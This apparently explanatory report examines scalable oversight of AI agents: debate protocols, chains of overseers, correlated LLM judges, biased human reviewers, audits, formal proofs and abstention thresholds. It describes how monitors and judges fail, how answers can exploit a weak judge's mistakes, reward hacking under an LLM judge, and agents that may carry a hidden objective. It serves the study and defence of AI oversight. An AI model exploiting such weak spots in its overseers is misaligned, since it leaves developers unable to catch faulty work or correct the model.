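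For the billing program, the claim that all 100 steps are correct is fragile in this sense. A claim that rests on many overlapping tests can be more stable, because one faulty test changes little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker instead for mathematical proofs, where one false step can ruin the result.

Stability also affects how much training is needed. With q subclaims per round and d rounds, simple recursive debate may need about q^d debates before the judge catches one flaw, or 1,000 for ten subclaims and three rounds. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d, or 64 for three rounds if ρ is 4. However, the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. This bound comes from a worst-case construction, and a trained model might need far less computation.

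The method may reject a correct argument if the argument isn't stable. The guarantee against false arguments doesn't require stability, so the method errs towards false rejection. But the guarantee covers average rewards over many questions and doesn't ensure the right verdict on each one. It also assumes that human judgments in the last round are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that systematic human errors still need a solution. The first version of their paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the 2026 version corrects the theorem.

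### Tests of debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full experiment with prover-estimator debate, using language models and tasks with checkable answers. They report problems with the incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Tests of simpler forms of debate have been more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with an LLM judge's scores as the reward. With a single model, the scores kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate reduced this problem.

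In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, selecting the answers a weaker judge preferred sometimes favoured ones that exploited the judge's mistakes. More rounds of debate reduced this, so in these tests a longer exchange made the judgments more robust instead of adding errors. But optimising both debaters worked no better than optimising one against a fixed critic, within the margin of error.

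Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on advice from a single model only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. These three studies used tasks where the researchers could check the answers, such as code, logic and mathematics, so they don't show how often obfuscated arguments would arise on questions that nobody can check.

### Chains of overseers

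In nested oversight, an overseer approves a slightly stronger model, which then oversees the next, so that no overseer has to check a far stronger model directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate how likely such a chain is to succeed.

They treat each step as a game between an overseer with rating G and an overseen model with rating H. Both ratings measure skill in that particular game. On the Elo scale, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the overseer's chance of winning as

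p = 1/(1 + 10^((H - G)/400))

The chain fails if any step fails, so when the steps are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the overseer is closer in ability to the model it oversees, but it also adds chances to fail.

To see which effect is larger, suppose that every point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, and let a be the overseer's advantage in the game against a model of equal ability. With n equal steps, H - G is Δ/n - a at every step, and the chance of success is

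(1/(1 + 10^((Δ/n - a)/400)))^n

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 85% |

If the overseer has no advantage over a system of equal ability, it is best to cover the ability gap between them in one step, because even the smallest possible step succeeds only about half the time and every extra step adds a similar risk of failure. If the overseer has a large advantage, small steps are very safe, and splitting the gap into more of them helps a lot, up to a point.

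When the advantage a is very large, the chance of failure over n steps is roughly n × 10^((Δ/n - a)/400), where Δ is the gap. This is smallest when n = Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap. For a gap of 800 points, that is between four and five steps.

If overseers gain more from general ability than the models they oversee do, later steps become easier and longer chains work better. If the overseen models gain more, an early advantage can disappear, and beyond some point a single step is best again.

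### Success rates in four games

Engels and colleagues estimated these quantities for language models in four games. The overseer had to identify a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find hidden functions in computer code, or monitor an AI in a simulated scenario. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena rating and chose the best number of steps for each game. The table gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds across a gap of 400 points.

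| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The 51.7 percent success rate in Debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. That rate makes Debate look far safer than the other games, but a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins. The success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

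In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, and the best number of steps was two for a middle range of gaps and one for larger gaps.

These percentages are not forecasts for real oversight. The games are simplified, the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers assigned the roles through prompts instead of training models for them. They also tested only single steps and calculated the chain results by assuming the steps are independent.

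That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If failures tend to occur together, the whole chain is more likely to succeed, just as it is under the rule that every step must pass.

A more worrying kind of dependence arises if a model passes its own test but is a worse overseer than its rating suggests. Suppose that in the four-step chain with an 88 percent chance of success, each new overseer falls another 100 points short of its expected skill. The steps' success rates are then 97, 95, 91 and 85 percent, and the chain's chance of success drops to 71 percent, which could not be predicted from the first step alone.

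Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem for plans in which each generation of AI agents supplies the evidence that the next is safe. If the new agent will also do safety research, the developer must both show that the agent has no hidden objective and estimate whether people and existing agents can judge its research well enough to assess the generation after it. An approval that covers only the agent's own behaviour doesn't establish whether they can judge that research, and the next approval depends on it.

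## Ways to stop errors from accumulating

The best way to stop errors from accumulating depends on the kind of error. Repeating a judgment reduces random error but not bias. Comparing the overseer's marks with known answers reveals bias, but takes expert time. If somebody can state a claim precisely, a computer can sometimes check it exactly, which prevents errors from accumulating even over a thousand steps. When no available judgment is good enough, the overseer can decline to give one.

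### What one check is worth

Suppose an agent gets a hard step right 55 percent of the time, so the odds that an attempt is right are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22 to 1. A check then accepts 80 percent of right attempts and 20 percent of wrong ones. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the effect from Bayes' rule:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (true-acceptance rate / false-acceptance rate)

The ratio is 4, so the odds that an accepted attempt is right are 4.9 to 1, or 83 percent. A second check with the same rates and independent errors multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 19.6 to 1, or 95 percent. Five such checks raise the chance to 99.9 percent.

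The two checks together reject 36 percent of correct attempts, so the agent makes about 2.7 attempts for each one it accepts. With five checks, it makes about 5.5 attempts, or roughly 33 model calls including the checks. Reaching 99.9 percent accuracy by majority vote would take about 950 attempts if each is correct 55 percent of the time.

To be useful, a check must reject flawed work as well as accept sound work. The lenient process reward model that accepted 95 percent of correct steps has a ratio of only 1.4, compared with 9.9 for the overseer who catches 90 percent of flaws. Two independent checks by that overseer are about as effective as 14 by the lenient model.

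The second check's rates have to hold for work that the first check has already passed. Suppose the two checks tend to miss the same errors, so that the second accepts 60 percent of the wrong attempts that the first accepted, instead of 20 percent. Its ratio falls to 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the chance that an accepted attempt is right rises only from 83 to 87 percent. If the second check always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 83 percent.

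Good checks are practical even for very large tasks, because the number needed per part grows with the logarithm of the number of parts. Aksu considers a question split into three parts, each of which is split into three again, down to four levels, giving 121 parts. Without checks, errors multiply through such a tree as they do in iterated amplification. If each part starts out right 55 percent of the time, getting the whole tree right 99 percent of the time requires an error rate of about 1 in 12,000 per part, which takes seven independent checks with a ratio of 4. A tree with 100 times as many parts would need ten, but it is hard to find ten checks that don't share mistakes.

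### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, the system asked fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It made all the moves correctly.

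If each copy is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the answer that first leads by k votes is right with probability

1/(1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)

The odds rule applies here too, as each vote of the lead multiplies the odds of a correct move by p/(1 - p). With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a run without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. A lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. Even if each copy were wrong one time in ten, a lead of eight would be enough, and would take about ten votes per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more votes per step.

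The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The model only had to apply a strategy given in the prompt. That strategy had one right move for each position, so the system could count votes by looking for identical answers. Each copy of the model received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, which kept old mistakes and irrelevant text out of its context. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate beforehand, and it did not rise noticeably as they added disks.

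Voting after every move was also important, because two long answers rarely match exactly, even when both are mostly right. By the paper's formula, at an error rate of 1 percent, voting only once every 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting after every move, and voting once every 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much.

Some errors were still correlated. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded very long answers and any in the wrong format. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected by chance. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on even one of the million moves, voting would very probably have selected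 the wrong answer and ruined the run.

Most of the billing task is less suitable for voting, because two sound ways to store exchange rates won't match word for word. Reliability amplification faces the same obstacle. An overseer's marks are easier to vote on, because each mark is either "sound" or "flawed" and identical marks can be counted. But the right mark still has to be the more common one at every step. If step 9 rounds the exchange rate in a way that looks harmless, the overseer will usually mark it "sound", and the error will get through even with a hundred votes.

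### Nine judges, two effective votes

Judges from different companies can make correlated mistakes, so combining them may help less than developers often hope. Kohli tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 across all pairs of judges, so the formula for correlated judges gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would provide more than 2.6 independent votes.

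The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if they were independent.

People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were again worth only two votes on Kohli's other main test, where they chose between two answers and the right choice was definite. On that test, the best judge scored 95.5 percent and the panel scored 92.7 percent.

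The obvious fixes helped little. Judges from different families still had an average error correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same family. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Qian and colleagues had more success weighting judges of summaries and other generated text, where their method consistently beat plain averaging. But weights can only shift influence among the judges a developer already has, and picking the single best judge requires known answers.

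Han and Kim found a similar pattern with newer models. In comparisons where three inexpensive judges from different companies each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8 percent of the time. If their disagreements were independent, the rate would be 3.5 percent. However, each comparison had only one human vote, and an unusual vote would lead every sensible judge to disagree with it.

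The error that remains after many votes comes from cases where most judges are wrong. Suppose each judge is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary steps, but only 30 percent of the time on the 5 percent of steps that involve currencies without small units. A single judge is wrong on 13 percent of all steps. Three votes reduce this to 6.6 percent and 101 votes to 5.0 percent, where it stays. Aksu proves in general that with enough votes, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared causes make judges less accurate but never worse than chance, voting still works but takes more votes.

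A check that uses different evidence can catch errors in those cases. For example, the result of a test purchase in yen doesn't depend on a model's recall of how many decimal places the yen has. A test purchase takes longer than collecting one more vote, but the tenth vote from a panel like Kohli's adds almost no information.

### People who have already seen the answer

A human reviewer can also repeat a model's mistakes, even after looking for evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received suggested research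 questions written by GPT-4.

GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. Participants ended up right 74 percent of the time without the suggestions and 73 percent with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer unread. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a later group that earned $15 for every correct answer. The research had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in an answer, even though an answer with some true details can still be wrong.

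Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73 percent of the time. That is no better, but their errors may be less tied to the model's. If a reviewer with 73 percent accuracy and a model with 75 percent err independently, they would agree on 62 percent of questions, and the odds rule gives an 89 percent chance that an answer they agree on is right. The real gain would be smaller because some questions are hard for both. Ten people are also too few for a precise estimate. Still, the calculation is a good reason to have reviewers do their own research and commit to an answer before they see the model's. This saves no research time, and somebody else has to settle the disagreements.

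In an earlier experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The version of *Confirmation Bias* published in 2026 stresses that these disappointing results apply only to the simple methods it tested. The models were also much weaker than current ones. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its record gives reviewers more reason to trust it when it is wrong.

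### Fixed reference items

Anchors, which are reference items whose correct scores are already known, let the developer adjust for a standard that slowly shifts. Voting and extra checks can't fix this problem. Each month the developer mixes the same anchors into the overseer's ordinary work without revealing which items they are. If their average score rises by half a point, the overseer has become more generous, and the developer can subtract half a point from that month's other scores.

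Suppose a single rating has a random error of 1 point. With 100 anchors, the average has a standard error of 0.1, and the developer has an 80 percent chance of noticing a shift of 0.28 points. Detecting a bias of 0.1 points, which adds up to 10 points over the 100-step billing task, takes about 785 anchors, all of which somebody has to score carefully in advance.

Anchors reveal only the biases they trigger. If every anchor is written in plain prose, the average won't show that the overseer favours confident prose. A developer who suspects this bias can include each step twice, once with a confident explanation and once without. Anchors also go out of date, for example when the shop starts selling subscriptions. An agent that trains on them will also learn to do well on them. The developer can therefore replace a fifth of the anchors at a time, which keeps some overlap between the old set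 and the new one.

A whole system can also serve as an anchor. Comparing each new release of the billing agent with the original release as well as with its predecessor reveals slow drift, but it doubles the number of comparisons and requires keeping the original in working order.

### Comparing distant versions directly

After many releases, the original may be so much worse than the latest version that comparing them gives little information about recent changes. Comparing versions both a few and many releases apart solves this. In the example of eleven versions, adding one direct comparison between the first and the last cut the false gap from 87 to 16 Elo.

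With 64 releases, the overseer can compare each one with the releases 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places earlier. Any two releases are then at most six links apart, instead of up to 63 in a simple chain. A constant bias of 0.05 log-odds per comparison adds up to 0.3 over six links, compared with 3.15 over 63. The variance from random error also falls to about a tenth. This takes six comparisons per release instead of one, and the developer has to keep the last 32 releases running. SWIM tournaments reduce the number of comparisons, but they don't guarantee links between old and new versions.

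As with the eleven versions, no such design removes a bias that fits a single scale, such as a preference for longer answers.

### How many audits reveal a 5-point bias

An audit compares the overseer's verdict with the truth. The developer picks whole trajectories at random, and an expert examines each one as thoroughly as necessary, for example by reading all 100 steps, running the program and making test purchases in every currency. Because the audit covers the complete result, it catches errors that no single step reveals, such as a mismatch between cents and euros.

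Let b be the bias the developer wants to detect, and let s be the standard deviation of the overseer's error from one trajectory to the next. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of audits is about

n = 7.85 × s²/b²

Suppose the overseer scores trajectories out of 100, and its errors have a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20. The formula gives 7.85 × 400/25, or 126 audits. Pass-or-fail verdicts need more audits because their errors vary more. If the overseer wrongly accepts 10 percent of all trajectories and wrongly rejects 5 percent, the reported pass rate is 5 percentage points too high. Each verdict's error is then +100, 0 or -100 points, with a standard deviation of 38.

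| Overseer's verdict | Standard deviation of the error | Audits to detect 5 points | Audits to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 10 points | 32 | 785 |
| Score out of 100 | 20 points | 126 | 3,140 |
| Pass or fail, 15% of verdicts wrong | 38 points | about 460 | about 11,800 |

At three hours each, 460 audits take almost 1,400 hours. Longer trajectories take longer to audit, but the developer doesn't need more audits unless the overseer's errors also become more variable. The number of audits needed is nearly the same for 10,000 trajectories as for a million.

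The developer has to audit a random sample of runs. Auditing only suspicious runs finds more errors per hour, but it can't show how often the overseer is wrong about runs that look fine. The audit results also stop being valid when the agent trains against the overseer. And a few hundred audits can't rule out rare disasters. If one run in 1,000 destroys customer records, the developer needs about 3,000 audits for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such run.

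Verdicts from a model can replace only some of this work. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and others that when a judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Even a better judge may not reduce it much. In the pass-or-fail example, the true pass rate is 75 percent and the overseer is right 85 percent of the time. If the developer estimates the pass rate by combining the audits with the overseer's verdicts on the unaudited runs, in the best proportion, this reduces the number of audits needed by only a third.

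### Exact checks

With ordinary checking, a longer argument is more likely to contain an unnoticed flaw. Machine-checked proofs avoid this. A program accepts such a proof only if every step, written in a formal language, follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The false-acceptance rate in the odds rule is then practically zero. A bug in the checking program could still let a false proof through, but that risk applies once to the whole proof rather than anew at each step.

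Lean is the best-known system of this kind. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking, and mathematicians who have never met can contribute parts of the same proof. They don't have to trust each other's work, because Lean checks every part.

Programs can have such proofs too. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), described in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI without special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. The proof covers every input of the stated kind, not just those that somebody thought to test.

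People must still judge whether the statement expresses what they want. A second 2026 talk, also titled *Lean*, gives the zlib theorem, which states that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gibibyte (about a billion bytes), at any compression level, returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged both times would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover speed. Users depend on tests or further theorems to check compression and speed.

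For the billing program, a developer might prove that every refund uses the exchange rate of the original sale. If the formal definition of a refund leaves out partial refunds, the proof can be valid while customers receive the wrong amount. Someone still has to judge whether the statement is right, but it is much shorter than the program. Many requirements, such as a clear error message, have no obvious formal statement.

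The other difficulty is translating proofs into formal language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out that formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with AI help. Work like the zlib proof suggests that AI will increasingly do this itself. Meanwhile, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues propose a halfway method. A language model rewrites an ordinary proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning in plain language, and then checks every block separately. Longer proofs are split into more blocks, so the length of each block stays about the same.

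In one example, an early lemma showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as if it had shown the stronger claim that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. The model caught the mistake when the lemma's exact conclusion was placed next to the step that used it. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, the method found clearly more errors and raised fewer false alarms than a model that read each paper whole.

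Because the checker is a language model, its mistakes also accumulate as proofs get longer. If it wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound blocks, a sound proof with 20 blocks passes 67 percent of the time. If the proof must pass eight independent runs, that falls to 4 percent. Barkallah and colleagues therefore use another model call to decide which objections are serious. They also found that more runs catch more real errors but raise more false alarms. The rewriting can also go wrong, for instance by silently repairing a flaw, so they have a model compare the new version with the original.

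### Declining to judge

An overseer who is unsure can refer the case to an expert instead of guessing. Aksu gives a standard rule, which is to accept the work if the probability that it is wrong is less than the cost of referral divided by the cost of a wrong acceptance. If an expert review costs $500 and a faulty billing release costs $10,000, the overseer should accept the release when the probability of a fault is below 5 percent.

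This requires probabilities that the developer can trust. An alternative is to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer labels a sample of cases, sorts them by the overseer's score and looks for a threshold above which errors are demonstrably rare. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) examines how many labels are needed to keep the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target to at most 10 percent. With 20 candidate thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 10 percent takes 51 labelled cases above the threshold if none are errors, and about 195 if 5 percent are. Certifying an error rate of at most 5 percent takes 104 cases with no errors.

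The 51 cases must all score above the threshold. If 40 percent of trajectories score that high, the developer has to label about 130 to get them. Balaji tried the method on grade-school mathematics with seven small models and 67 to 158 labelled problems each. With a target of three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, the method issued a certificate in at most 10 percent of trials for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score. A better procedure raised the average share of accepted solutions from 5 to 16 percent, which still leaves most of the work to an expert.

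For long tasks, it matters whether the guarantee covers steps or whole trajectories. To keep the error rate of 100-step trajectories below 10 percent by certifying steps, the developer would need to keep the error rate per step below about 0.1 percent. By Balaji's formula, this takes around 5,300 labelled steps without an error. Certifying trajectories directly takes 51 trajectories without an error. These contain 5,100 steps, so the amount of reading is about the same, but step labels miss flaws that appear only when steps interact.

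When the method rarely issues a certificate, most of its certificates can be wrong without violating the guarantee. If it issued one in 5 percent of trials, for example, every certificate could be wrong and the failure rate would still be within the 10 percent limit. In Balaji's simulations, the method failed in at most 0.3 percent of trials overall, but in one setting 69 percent of its certificates were wrong. Most of the wrong certificates missed the target narrowly, typically by 4 to 12 percent of its value.

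A certificate also applies only to cases like those in the labelled sample. When Balaji applied the thresholds to a harder set of problems, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of 45 combinations, but it never did on easier problems. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions raised the error rate among accepted solutions to 1.12–1.52 times the target in three of the four certified combinations. A developer who uses the overseer's scores to select or train an agent therefore has to label a new sample afterwards.

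### Where to put the expensive checks

Few developers can run several independent checks on every step, but some steps need them much more than others. In one agent run described by Wang and colleagues, only two of the 98 actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

Suppose each check misses 10 percent of flawed actions. Checking all 98 actions once leaves a 10 percent chance that a flawed message is sent. Checking only the two outside actions, with two independent checks each, takes four checks and reduces that chance to 1 percent. The mistake may come from an earlier step, such as misreading an address, but the checks only have to catch it before the agent sends the message.

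The developer has to know in advance which actions have outside effects, and an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to cause such effects in ways nobody listed. This approach also doesn't catch omissions such as the missing refund code, which only a check of the finished program will reveal.
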